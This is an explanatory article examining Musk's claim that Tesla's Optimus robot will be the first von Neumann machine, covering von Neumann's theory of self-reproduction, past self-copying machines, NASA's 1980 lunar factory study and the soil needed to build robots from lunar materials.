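# Musk's claim that Tesla's Optimus robot will be the first von Neumann machine

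## What Musk said, and what he was answering

On 3 February 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be the first von Neumann machine. A von Neumann machine, in the sense Musk intended, builds working copies of itself from the materials around it, and nobody has built one. It is named after John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked out the logic of self-copying in the 1940s and 1950s. The idea has long appealed to people who want to settle other worlds, because one shipment of such machines could in principle grow into an industry with no further deliveries from Earth.

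The day before Musk made the claim, SpaceX had announced that it was taking over xAI, his artificial intelligence company, and that it hoped eventually to launch a terawatt of AI computers into orbit every year. (A terawatt is a million million watts, about twice the average electricity use of the United States.) The programmer Ryan Dahl wrote on X that if this became real it would be one of the strangest science-fiction timelines imaginable, and asked, "Is this how von Neumann probes start?" Musk replied, "Yes." "Optimus will be the first Von Neumann machine," he wrote, "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable planet." *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet* (Shaikh, 2026) gives both posts in full.

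"By itself" could mean without people, so that robots do all the work and perhaps make all the decisions, or without supplies, so that nothing more comes from Earth after the first landing. Only the second meaning describes a von Neumann machine in the strict sense. A Mars base that ran without humans but received computer chips from Earth every couple of years would fit only the first. Musk did not specify which he meant in February, but he did in August, as discussed below.

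"Civilization" is vaguer. Robots that copy themselves need mines, power, furnaces and workshops, and one could call those a civilization of a sort even if nobody lives there. But Musk usually seems to want people there too. Gerut (2026), in *'Pure insanity'*, reported that he told investors in August 2026 of his aim to build a colony of a million people on Mars. So he most likely means that robots prepare a world and people then move in. This requires more than self-copying, since settlers need air, food and housing on top of everything the robots need, but it is easier in one respect, because settlers can repair things and bring cargo.

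Musk did not say what makes a planet "viable". A charitable reading is a body with solid ground, the right elements and enough sunlight. He almost certainly did not mean a planet where humans could walk around unprotected, since his own plans begin with the airless Moon. If "viable" just means "a place where this would work", his sentence is true by definition.

### Machine, probe and computer

Computer scientists also use "von Neumann machine" to mean a computer that holds its program and data in the same memory and works through instructions one after another. Von Neumann described that design in 1945, and nearly every laptop and phone descends from it. Musk was not using the term in this sense.

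Dahl asked about a von Neumann probe, a self-copying machine sent to other worlds, whose copies travel on to further ones. Von Neumann studied self-copying in the abstract, and other people applied the idea to spacecraft after his death in 1957. Press accounts of Musk's posts often credit von Neumann with the spacecraft itself. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) more accurately credits him with the logic of self-replicating systems.

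The distinction matters because Dahl asked about probes and Musk replied about a machine. A population of robots that copies itself on Mars and stays there is a von Neumann machine. To be a von Neumann probe, it would also have to build the ships that carry its copies away, and no one yet knows how to build ships that can travel between stars. Musk has used both names for Optimus, apparently as synonyms, and has said little about how the copies would leave.

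### Who owns the parts of the plan

Tesla first showed Optimus in 2022. It walks on two legs, and Tesla intends it for household chores and for repetitive or dangerous factory work, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. Tesla is still developing it. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that he expects Tesla to be making a very useful version at scale in roughly the last quarter of 2027.

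SpaceX runs the satellite internet service Starlink and builds rockets, including Starship, on which all of Musk's plans for other worlds depend. Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. In March 2025, xAI bought X in a $33 billion all-stock deal (Gerut, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). SpaceX later bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, with $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The merger brought the rockets, Starlink, Grok and X into one company (Mogensen, *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*), but it did not include Tesla's Optimus robot.

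Tesla owns Optimus and SpaceX owns the rockets, but the two companies have ties. Tesla disclosed in January 2026 that it had invested $2 billion in xAI, and it sold xAI $430 million of battery storage during 2025. The companies have also begun to combine their software. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026), a Korean news report from 2 December 2026, describes a system called Groktimus, which joins Tesla's vision technology for cars and robots to SpaceX's Grok. Musk demonstrated it by having it play a computer game. If Optimus ends up running on something like it, SpaceX will own part of the robot's software.

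Musk has posted about Optimus building civilization on another planet, but the robot is a Tesla product and cannot get there without SpaceX's ships. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet* pointed out that Musk did not explain in February how Optimus would fit into SpaceX's plans. A full merger of the two companies may settle the matter. Musk owns nearly a fifth of Tesla and holds voting control of SpaceX, and he has called a combination "a good idea", according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the talks had progressed but "we have not yet reached agreement and we cannot guarantee that we will." CNBC's sources expect a deal by Christmas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

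### From satellites to self-copying robots

Musk answered a question about computers in orbit with a claim about a humanoid robot, and the connection is not obvious. The plan Dahl had read was for orbital data centers, satellites that carry AI computers and run them on sunlight. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Musk Eyes Space Based Data Centers* reports that Musk's memo announcing the merger proposed a constellation of a million satellites, with each ton supplying 100 kilowatts of computing, and that he saw a path to launching a terawatt a year from Earth. The satellites would not copy themselves. Shaikh guessed that Musk imagined computers in space controlling robots on other planets.

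Musk's memo points to a plainer connection through money and transport. Near the end, he wrote that space-based data centers "will fund and enable self-growing bases on the Moon", then a civilization on Mars, then expansion into the universe. The word "self-growing" appeared in SpaceX's announcement a day before Musk answered Dahl, so his reply was not a joke he made up on the spot.

The memo also uses the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by how much power they control. A Type I civilization controls roughly the power available on its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. Musk shortens the upper two to K2 and K3. In the memo, as quoted by Universe Today, he called the million satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

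In an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk said that harnessing even a millionth of the Sun's energy would take about 100,000 times as much electricity as humanity now generates, give or take a factor of ten. That figure is too low. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the world's power stations average about 3.5 × 10¹², so a millionth of the Sun's output is nearer 100 million times present generation. Launching a terawatt a year, SpaceX would need some 380 million years to reach that millionth. Musk proposed in the interview to move production to the Moon and launch satellites from there with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that needs no rockets, at perhaps a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) a year. That would still take 380,000 years. No steady launch rate that Musk has mentioned would get anywhere near K2. Only machinery that multiplies could, which is a reason to treat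 self-copying as a serious part of his plan, whatever its chances of success.

### From one robot to an industry

Musk made the claim before February and has repeated it several times since, but what he says will copy itself has changed.

In November 2025 Musk posted that "Optimus will be the Von Neumann probe." He had just told Tesla's shareholders that the company would build a production line for a million robots a year in Fremont, California, and then one for ten million a year in Texas, and that a site on Mars might one day make a hundred million. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals what will make Optimus’ ridiculous production targets feasible* took the post as a hint that Tesla would reach these numbers by having Optimus robots build more Optimus robots. Automating a factory on Earth, where ordinary suppliers are available, is far more modest than what a probe would have to do.

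In the February post, Musk still referred to Optimus in the singular, but now described it as building civilization on other planets "by itself". On 21 March he added solar panels to the claim. Basenor's *Elon Musk* (2026), an article on the website of a company that sells Tesla accessories, paraphrased him as saying that Optimus and solar panels together would become the first von Neumann probe, able to copy itself fully from raw materials found in space.

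In June Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked on X whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe, which he thought might be the fastest way to explore the galaxy, "but without humans". Armstrong meant a spacecraft, but Musk replied that the first such probe would be "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels", so he was now describing many robots rather than one. The exchange renewed speculation that Tesla and SpaceX would merge, with Optimus providing the labour and Starship the transport, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock In Focus*.

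In a late August post about SpaceX's plan for a spaceport in Louisiana, Musk described the project as one piece of "the K2 puzzle", along with huge output of solar cells and AI chips, millions of humanoid robots, and a mass driver on the Moon. He said about a million Optimus robots and roughly one gigawatt of solar power would make up the first von Neumann probe, which he defined as "a system capable of replicating itself entirely from local materials". It would work, he said, "on any sufficiently large planet or moon". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says 1 Million Optimus Robots, 1 GW of Solar* (2026) reported the post, which is the latest reported version of the claim and the fullest.

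Musk may have retreated from claiming that one robot could do everything to claiming that a million could do it together, or he may only have clarified what he meant. "Optimus" can refer to the product as well as a single machine, just as people who say the Model T put America on wheels don't mean one car. The November post came straight after a speech about production lines for millions of robots, so Musk was probably thinking of a fleet all along, though the posts alone don't prove it.

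Either way, the later version is much easier to defend. A single humanoid robot has two hands and whatever tools someone gives it. It cannot refine aluminium or grow a silicon crystal by hand, just as one person on an empty continent could not make a telephone, which takes a whole economy. If anything in what Musk describes can copy itself, it is the whole landed industry, with the robots as its labour force.

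Even so, the self-copying system Musk described in August includes only workers and electricity. It leaves out the mines, refineries, machine tools and chip plants needed to turn rock into robots, though he had just listed chip and solar-cell production among the other things K2 requires. The first million robots might bring that equipment with them or build it from nothing after they land. Either way, the system has to copy the equipment too, because a second million robots without a second set of factories would have to share the first set's machines.

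The August version is also easier to dispute than the February one, because "entirely from local materials" rules out imports and "by itself" did not. SpaceX has described the plan differently to investors. In the regulatory filings before its stock market debut in June 2026, Gerut reported, the company described lunar factories that would mine aluminium, titanium and silicon for AI satellites but would receive their chips and some other materials from Earth. On SpaceX's earnings call in early August, three weeks before the post about the million robots, Musk was vaguer still, saying that SpaceX would put up the factories there and the robots would "be helpful with that." Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX employee who now runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, told Gerut that he expects such factories to arrive in pieces from Earth and be assembled on the surface.

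SpaceX has good reason to word its filings more carefully than Musk words his posts, and the filings are probably closer to what its engineers expect to attempt first. They describe a lunar factory that makes most of a satellite's mass and imports the chips. Such a factory could be very useful, and perhaps very profitable, but it would not be a von Neumann machine, because it could not double unless the supply of chips from Earth doubled too.

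"Sufficiently large" is a smaller problem. It is more definite than "viable", but as written it covers too many places. Saturn's moon Titan is larger than Mercury, but sunlight at Saturn's distance from the Sun is about a hundredth as strong as it is at Earth. Solar panels rated at one gigawatt near Earth would produce around ten megawatts there, even before losses from Titan's thick haze. Musk proposes to build on the Moon and Mars, so those are the fair places to test his claim.

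In these posts, Musk has never said when Optimus will become a von Neumann machine. He has dated other predictions, giving the end of 2027 for a useful Optimus and, in the podcast interview, 30 to 36 months for space to become the cheapest place to run AI. Ryan Westerdahl, who spent nearly a decade at SpaceX as an engineer, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years and a little on the optimistic side." The von Neumann claim can't be checked against a deadline, but one can still ask whether a million robots and a gigawatt of panels could do what he says they will.

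## How a machine can build a copy of itself

In the 1940s there were plausible reasons to think that no machine could copy itself, even in principle. A lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts, and a machine that makes another machine seems to need a full description of its product plus the rules for making it. Each generation should therefore be a little simpler than its parent, until one is too simple to build another. A second objection was that if a machine works from a plan of itself, and the plan is part of the machine, then the plan has to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which grew out of a 1980 summer study, collects these objections and adds that no number of cars can make the assembly line that builds them, an objection that fits Optimus rather well.

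Von Neumann noticed that living things contradict the factory argument, since organisms produce others like themselves and, over geological time, have produced more complicated ones. In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that either conclusion can seem obvious, depending on whether one is thinking of organisms or machine tools. He resolved this by describing a machine that could reproduce itself. After his death, Arthur Burks edited his Illinois lectures and an unfinished manuscript, and published them as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

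### Constructor, copier, controller and tape

The design has three working units and a tape. The constructor, A, reads a coded description of a machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it. It is a universal constructor, meaning it can build anything those parts allow, given the right description. The copier, B, duplicates a description without building what it describes. The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. The tape holds the description. Von Neumann imagined the tape as a chain of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint stood for a 1 and a joint without one stood for a 0.

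Write φ(X) for the tape that describes some machine X. Then the process runs like this:

1. C starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies.
2. C starts A, which reads one copy and builds X, using up that copy as it goes.
3. C fastens the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The result is X with its own description attached. So far X could be anything, a lawnmower for instance. Now let X be A + B + C, the machine itself:

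(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

Von Neumann expected people to call this circular. He answered that he had specified A, B and C in terms that apply to any X before choosing one, so he could then choose the machine itself as X.

In this basic version the parent ends up without a tape, because it has used one copy and given the other to its offspring. Burks pointed out that the parent can keep a tape if B makes three copies instead of two. Exponential growth requires that third copy, because a parent without a tape cannot reproduce again.

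The machine avoids the regress by using the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them. The tape describes only A, B and C. It needs no description of itself because the copier duplicates whatever is on it. Both uses are necessary. Without a copier, the constructor could build a second constructor, but that one would have no tape and so couldn't reproduce. The copier alone would only make more tapes. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, makes this a test for any mathematical definition of self-reproduction, which should include the whole assembly but exclude the constructor alone and the copier alone.

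Von Neumann considered having the machine inspect itself and copy what it found, but he thought using a tape was easier. A machine's parts connect in every direction, so it is hard to track which ones have already been inspected, whereas a tape is a chain with a beginning and an end. He later gave a deeper reason, which *Dalek* (2026) repeats: a running machine changes while something examines it, but a tape can stay still. Other theorists have since found ways around the problem. By NASA's account, James Thatcher showed that a machine could carry a partial description of itself and infer the rest, and Richard Laing worked out schemes in which machines read one another. A complete tape is therefore not the only logically possible method, though it is probably the simplest.

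A machine can also build one more complex than itself, despite the objection that machines can only make simpler machines. If the description includes any further device D that the parent lacks, then A + B + C, working from φ(A + B + C + D), produces A + B + C + D with the longer tape attached. The extra complexity comes from the tape, so somebody must write it there or an accident must introduce it. A random error in the part of the tape that describes D passes to all later generations, while an error in the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the child sterile. Von Neumann took this capacity for inherited change as a mark of real self-reproduction, which separates his machine from a growing crystal. Living cells work in much the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it for their offspring, although von Neumann first presented his scheme in 1948, five years before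 anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann did think the factory argument held for small machines. He said that machines below some critical size can only make things simpler than themselves, but that above it the process can become "explosive". He had no good estimate of this threshold, but guessed that it lay in the millions of parts, counting very simple parts. Nobody has calculated it for real industrial components. A single robot with a toolbox is surely below any such threshold, but a whole industry staffed by robots might be above it, which is another reason to prefer Musk's later wording.

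### What the proof covers

Von Neumann first pictured his machine as a robot floating on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He described this kinematic model most fully to a few friends in June 1948, and Burks reconstructed the parts list from their notes and memories. Of the eight kinds of part, four handled signals and were in effect simple logic gates and a source of pulses. The others were a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when a pulse reaches it, a device that welds parts together, and one that cuts them apart. When a loose part bumps into the robot, the robot tests it. A part that contracts under a pulse, for example, must be a muscle. If that part is next on the tape, the robot welds it on. Otherwise it throws the part back and waits for another.

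This model leaves out fuel and force. Von Neumann meant to deal with energy later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. Nobody ever built the machine or even finished designing it, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting that would be easier to reason about, and von Neumann worked on it in 1952 and 1953. In this setting, space is an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and at each time step it changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Most squares start out blank, and a machine is a pattern of non-blank squares. It builds by extending an arm into blank territory and sending signals that turn blank squares into the states it needs. It builds the whole new machine in inactive form, copies its own tape into the new machine's memory, switches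 the new machine on, and withdraws the arm. Von Neumann completed the essential steps of this design, and Burks supplied the rest.

A working version took decades to build. John Kemeny, who popularised the idea in *Scientific American* in 1955, estimated that the machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, far more than computers of the day could handle. The first implementation, which altered the rules somewhat, appeared in 1995, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-copying machines. Its body took up about 6,300 squares, and the tape holding its description took up about 145,000, some 23 times as many.

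Von Neumann and Burks showed that self-copying involves no contradiction. Under at least one consistent set of rules, a machine made of simple parts can build a complete working copy of itself, and can also build things more complicated than itself. So nobody can dismiss Musk's claim on grounds of logic alone.

Von Neumann's grid model gives Musk's claim only limited support. Any blank square in the grid can become any part when it receives a signal, so the machine doesn't have to find ore or smelt it. The design assumes that the ground ahead of the constructing arm is blank, because the arm can't check. The machine also can't repair itself. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) observes that the model leaves open whether self-reproduction can arise under actual physical laws without ready-engineered components. Von Neumann himself said that by taking the parts for granted, he had discarded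 half of the problem, and possibly "the more important half".

In a modern robot factory, the tape would be a collection of design files and software, which computers can copy easily. Most of the difficulty is in the constructor. It need not be universal, since a self-copying industry only has to build the machines it uses. But the design files would have to describe every one of those machines, including furnaces, pumps and chip-making tools as well as the robots, in enough detail that no experienced human has to step in.

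### Three readings of the claim

Von Neumann also warned that one can make self-copying trivially easy by choosing the wrong parts. If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, he said, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it." NASA's example is a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot, complete in every other respect, to produce a duplicate of itself. (He thought parts could be too small as well. Someone who insists on placing every atom will get lost in physics and chemistry before reaching the question of organisation.)

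So it matters a great deal what Optimus would start from. There are three main possibilities, which correspond roughly to distinctions that *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) draws for self-copying machines in general.

The least demanding way for Optimus to copy itself is for the robots to assemble more Optimus robots from delivered motors, hands, batteries and computers. Jones and colleagues call this self-assembly, and Teslarati took Musk to mean this in November 2025. Doing it without human help would be a serious feat of robotics, much harder than inserting a fuse. But most of the complexity would still be in the delivered parts, and the number of robots could grow no faster than the supply of those parts.

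In a harder version, the robots also make the parts, from refined metal, plastic and silicon that someone else supplies. Jones and colleagues call this self-manufacturing. The robots would have to wind motors, cut gears and produce circuit boards, and also build the machines that do these things. The limits of this category are unclear because people can disagree about whether a raw material is a finished circuit board, a sheet of copper-clad plastic, or copper, glass and resin. Jones and colleagues leave that to the judgment of a reasonable person.

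In the hardest version, the robots dig up rock, extract the materials they need, and make everything from them, including the equipment for digging and extracting. Jones and colleagues call this autotrophic, a term from biology for organisms that live on inorganic matter. Kemeny described something similar in 1955 when he wrote that a living thing makes another like itself "out of inert matter surrounding it". Musk's August 2026 definition, which includes the phrase "entirely from local materials", also requires this. Such a system needs complete closure, meaning that it supplies all of its own materials, parts, energy and control. The lunar factory in SpaceX's filings would not meet this standard because it uses imported chips.

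Von Neumann's own floating robot only assembled parts it found ready-made, which someone could cite in defense of the easiest version. NASA criticizes the model on the same grounds, since the robot doesn't have to make the parts and they are already fairly sophisticated. But those parts were girders, switches and simple muscles, and nearly everything interesting about the finished machine came from how the robot put them together. An Optimus hand or computer is already complex before the robot assembles anything. The chemist Homer Jacobson, who built a self-copying model railway in 1958, described living things as "complex assemblies of simple parts" and models like his own as "simple assemblies of complex parts". A robot that bolts together finished limbs and computers is closer to Jacobson's trains than to a living thing.

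The easier versions could still be steps towards the hardest one. Freitas and Merkle report that the NASA team proposed to advance in roughly this order. Its robots would begin with circuit cards and limb sections, move on to chips, bearings and gears, and only later build the machines that make such parts.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would copy themselves using materials from air, water and soil and energy from sunlight. He thought the logic of self-copying was already solved and expected chemical engineering to be the hardest part. He estimated that, with luck, the project would take five to ten years and cost $50 million to $70 million, but nobody has built one in the 70 years since.

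### Would Optimus be the first?

People have built several machines that copy themselves in some sense, and they differ mainly in what their makers supplied.

In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger published a design for wooden blocks that reproduce when shaken. The blocks came in two shapes, A and B, which could hook together as A–B or B–A. Loose blocks in a shaken channel never joined up by themselves. But when one linked pair was added, the blocks that knocked against it tilted and hooked together in the same order, so an A–B pair produced only A–B pairs. The makers supplied the carefully carved blocks, the channel that kept them in line, and the shaking, while the first pair determined only the order in which the others linked.

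In 2003 Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds from a handful of ready-made subsystems, with the help of three assembly stations. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot made of identical cubes about four inches across. A stack of four cubes bent over, set one of its own cubes on the table, and added others from feeding stations until a second stack stood beside it. According to Cornell University's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), each cube contained a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication. The researchers fed in the cubes, and the table supplied the power. Because each new cube already held the program, the parent never had to copy a tape of instructions, which is half of what von Neumann's machine does.

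If assembling a copy from finished modules is enough, Optimus would not be the first von Neumann machine, even though it would be far more complicated than the stack of cubes that did this more than twenty years earlier.

RepRap, a 3D printer that prints parts for more 3D printers, went a step further by making some of its own components. On 29 May 2008, a RepRap built with parts printed by another RepRap made its first part, a belt tensioner. Jones and colleagues calculated that RepRap made 48% of its parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% including them. People supplied the motors, electronics, steel rods and plastic, and assembled the machine. The designers intended this, and compared the printer to clover, its owners to the bees that pollinate it, and useful printed objects to the nectar. This arrangement worked well, and they estimated that the number of RepRaps and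 related machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 by 2010. But Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, judged that RepRap was unlikely to make its own motors, cables and some of its electronics until the far future. Optimus needs those parts too. If it could make them all from refined materials, it would have a good claim to be the first machine to do so.

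The xenobots of 2021 are alive. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues report growing balls of about 3,000 frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. They put twelve of these in a dish with some 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into heaps, and over five days the larger heaps grew into new swimming balls. No new balls formed in dishes without parents. Replication lasted one generation in four of five trials and two generations in the fifth. An AI system then designed C-shaped parents, which produced up to four generations.

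The researchers had to supply fresh cells and move the offspring to a new dish each time. More importantly, the loose cells already contained the frog's genome and could stick together and grow hairs, so the parents did little more than gather them. The C-shaped parents also had round offspring, which is a serious shortcoming by von Neumann's standard of inherited change.

Hod Lipson, who led the Cornell work, argued that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. He and his colleagues noted that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. Most organisms would fail Musk's August test, because they depend on other living things for food or other services. But Jones and colleagues mention a few microbes that can live alone in essentially mineral surroundings and make complete copies of themselves without any manufactured inputs.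 If a cell counts as a machine, Optimus can't be the first von Neumann machine on any reading, because cells have been copying themselves for billions of years. If only artificial machines count, none has yet copied itself starting from rock. The microbes show that this kind of replication is physically possible, though they do it in water, with parts the size of molecules, and don't have to make an electric motor or a computer chip.

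## Making every part from local rock

To copy itself "entirely from local materials", as Musk put it in August, an industry on the Moon would have to make every part of its robots and of the machines that make those parts. People tend to underestimate what this requires. In a note printed with the 1980 lunar factory study, W. E. Bradley recalled an adviser to NASA asking why nobody had programmed a lathe to reproduce itself, since a properly operated lathe can make a lathe. Bradley replied that it would also need a driving motor, a tool grinder and cutting bits, among other things.

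A whole machine shop comes closer. Bradley had visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that built farm and papermaking machinery and had its own foundry, woodworking shop and toolmaking shop. He thought the company could duplicate itself with human workers, perhaps leaving out the foundry. But it would still need steel, abrasives and power from outside, and computer chips too if robots replaced the workers.

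### When the parts list ends

Closure has to cover energy and control as well as parts, and NASA sets three tests for each. For parts, the factory must be able to make every kind, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory with one machine for making ball bearings might pass the first test by producing every kind of bearing it uses. It would still fail the second if its other machines wore out bearings as quickly as that machine made them, and the third if the bearings for one copy of the factory took ten years to make when the plan allowed one year.

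Engineers can fill a gap by adding a machine, but the factory may be unable to make some of that machine's parts. According to NASA, this process ends if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If the average is one or more, the list of parts never ends and the factory can't reach closure.

Suppose the first design has N kinds of part, and the machines needed to make each kind add r new kinds on average. The machines that make the original parts then add rN kinds, the machines that make those add r²N, and so on. The total is N(1 + r + r² + …), which equals N/(1 − r) when r is below one. If N is 1,000, the total is 2,000 when r is 0.5, 10,000 when r is 0.9, and 100,000 when r is 0.99. A design can therefore meet NASA's condition and still need far too many kinds of part to be practical.

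Only new kinds of part count, so using standard parts lowers r. A furnace that uses the same bolts as everything else, for example, adds no bolts to the list. Earth's economy must satisfy the condition, because its machines are all made by other machines and there are a finite number of kinds. But the smallest set of machines that could do without the rest of the economy was unknown in 1980 and still is.

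Other studies from that time concluded that space factories that made products, but not copies of themselves, could supply 90 to 96% of their own needs. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamins", light items that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

### The 1980 lunar factory

The NASA team aimed higher. Freitas and Merkle report that its goal was 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, since people on Earth might still direct some of the work. The factory would start from a seed of 100 tons, very roughly the payload of four Apollo landings, and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. It would draw 1.7 megawatts, but estimates for the components added up to anything from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because the chemistry was uncertain. The team also assumed that the seed would copy its own mass in a year,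 then checked whether each group of machines could plausibly work fast enough to meet that rate.

After landing, robots put up a small solar array and a few radio beacons to steer by. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, level the ground. Five paving robots then melt the soil with focused sunlight to form a floor of basalt slabs. The mining robots also dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to the factory. They bring the waste back to fill the pit's inner edge, so the factory can later expand over it. Paving and unpacking together take the first year.

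*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, describes the chemistry that the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF) would use. An electric field first sorts powdered minerals suspended in a liquid. Hydrofluoric acid then turns the metals in them into fluoride salts, while the silicon leaves as a gas. The factory separates the salts of aluminium, iron, magnesium, calcium and titanium, then frees the metals by reacting the salts with sodium, which it recovers and reuses. This process adds to the items the factory must make, because hydrofluoric acid eats through ordinary pipes and the plant therefore needs special steel or wax linings.

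A casting robot presses patterns into wet plaster, or carves the shape directly if it has no pattern, then pours in molten aluminium. It has to work in a pressurised chamber because the water in the plaster would boil away in the lunar vacuum. For basalt parts it uses iron moulds, since plaster melts at almost the same temperature as basalt. Lasers trim the castings. The factory makes thin sheet by condensing aluminium vapour onto plaster. It slices some of the sheet into wire, which it insulates with spun basalt. A separate plant makes the computer chips.

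Finished parts go to a warehouse, and robots assemble them, inspect the results and install new machines at the factory's edge. A canopy of solar cells, three or four metres up on a light frame, supplies the electricity and is extended as the factory grows.

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, assumes that parts average 0.1 kilograms, so a 100-ton seed would need a million of them. To make them in a year, the casting robot would have to shape a mould about every 30 seconds without a break. That seems feasible for simple shapes but rather optimistic for a machine that also has to carve new ones.

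The design made closure look plausible but did not prove it. A full parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, so the team listed ordinary components, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that the factory could make each type. It analyzed the chemical elements more carefully and found that there would be barely enough hydrogen. The 4,000 tons of soil that the factory would process each year contain about 200 kilograms of it. The planned acids, water and ammonia would take 95% of that, leaving 5% for leaks and spills. Spacecraft have since found ice near the lunar poles, so a modern designer would have more hydrogen, but would have to build near the ice or haul it.

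### How much soil a kilogram of machine needs

The study measures the difficulty of getting each element by an extraction ratio, R, the kilograms of raw soil that the factory must process to make one kilogram of finished machine:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element in the soil that the factory extracts. An element that makes up 10% of the machine and 10% of the soil has an R of 1 if the factory extracts all of it. A factory that takes all its elements from the same soil only has to dig enough for the element with the highest R.

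NASA calculated the R required for full closure for three lists of materials, assuming average soil from the Moon's dark plains and 93% recovery of every element. R was 45 for the lunar factory's own list of 18 elements, 1,631 for a list of 28 elements based on the non-fuel materials Americans consumed in 1968, and 2,984 for a list of all 84 elements used in American industry. Making a 100-ton copy would therefore require processing 4,500, 163,100 or 298,400 tons of soil, depending on the list.

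The list matters so much because a small share of the mass is hard to get. All three lists passed 90% closure at an R between 2 and 14, but the last few percent took ten to a thousand times as much soil. NASA concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest. For full closure, a designer would have to build the machine around the elements that are plentiful in the local soil. According to the chemistry appendix, a factory extracting all 84 elements would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

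The 93% figure is optimistic for rare elements, because recovering nearly all of an element that makes up a few millionths of the soil is much harder than recovering most of the aluminium. If the factory recovered only half of a rare element, R would almost double.

### A humanoid robot made of lunar soil

The formula can be applied to a humanoid robot, although the composition here is an assumption and not Tesla's. Suppose that aluminium makes up 30% of the robot's mass, copper 5% and neodymium 0.5%. (Neodymium is a rare-earth metal used in the strongest permanent magnets.) With the soil figures from the 1980 study and the same 93% recovery, the results are:

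| Element | Assumed share of robot | Share of lunar soil | Soil per kg of robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5% | 14.4 parts per million | about 3,700 kg |
| Neodymium | 0.5% | 38.2 parts per million | about 140 kg |
| Aluminium | 30% | 6.8% | about 5 kg |

Tesla said its 2022 prototype weighed 73 kilograms. Building a robot of that weight would take about 270 tons of soil, nearly all of it to supply less than four kilograms of copper. Copper ore on Earth commonly contains around half a percent copper, about 350 times as much as this soil.

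A million robots, the number in Musk's August post, would require 270 million tons of soil. The largest mines on Earth move comparable amounts of rock in a year, so the digging is conceivable. But the factory would also have to treat all of it. Just heating that much soil by 1,000 degrees Celsius would take roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁷ joules, more than eight years of the full output of Musk's one gigawatt of solar power. Mirrors could supply some of that heat directly, and a clever process might avoid heating all the soil, but needing copper on the Moon is clearly a problem.

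Replacing all the copper in the assumed robot with aluminium wire cuts the soil needed for a million robots from 270 million tons to around 10 million. Aluminium conducts about 60% as well as copper but weighs less than a third as much, so a wire of the same length and resistance weighs about half as much. The extra aluminium brings that metal's R to just above 5, and neodymium now sets the total at about 140. If the designers also replace the permanent magnets with wire coils, the robots need no neodymium either.

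These substitutions make the robot worse. Aluminium wire takes up about 60% more space than the copper it replaces, and space is scarce inside a motor, especially one that has to fit in a hand or wrist. A motor with coils in place of magnets uses power to make its magnetic field, which drains the battery faster. A robot working at the bottom of a lunar pit could probably still do its job if it were bulkier and weaker than one sold for household chores, though it would have to be strong enough to build its successors.

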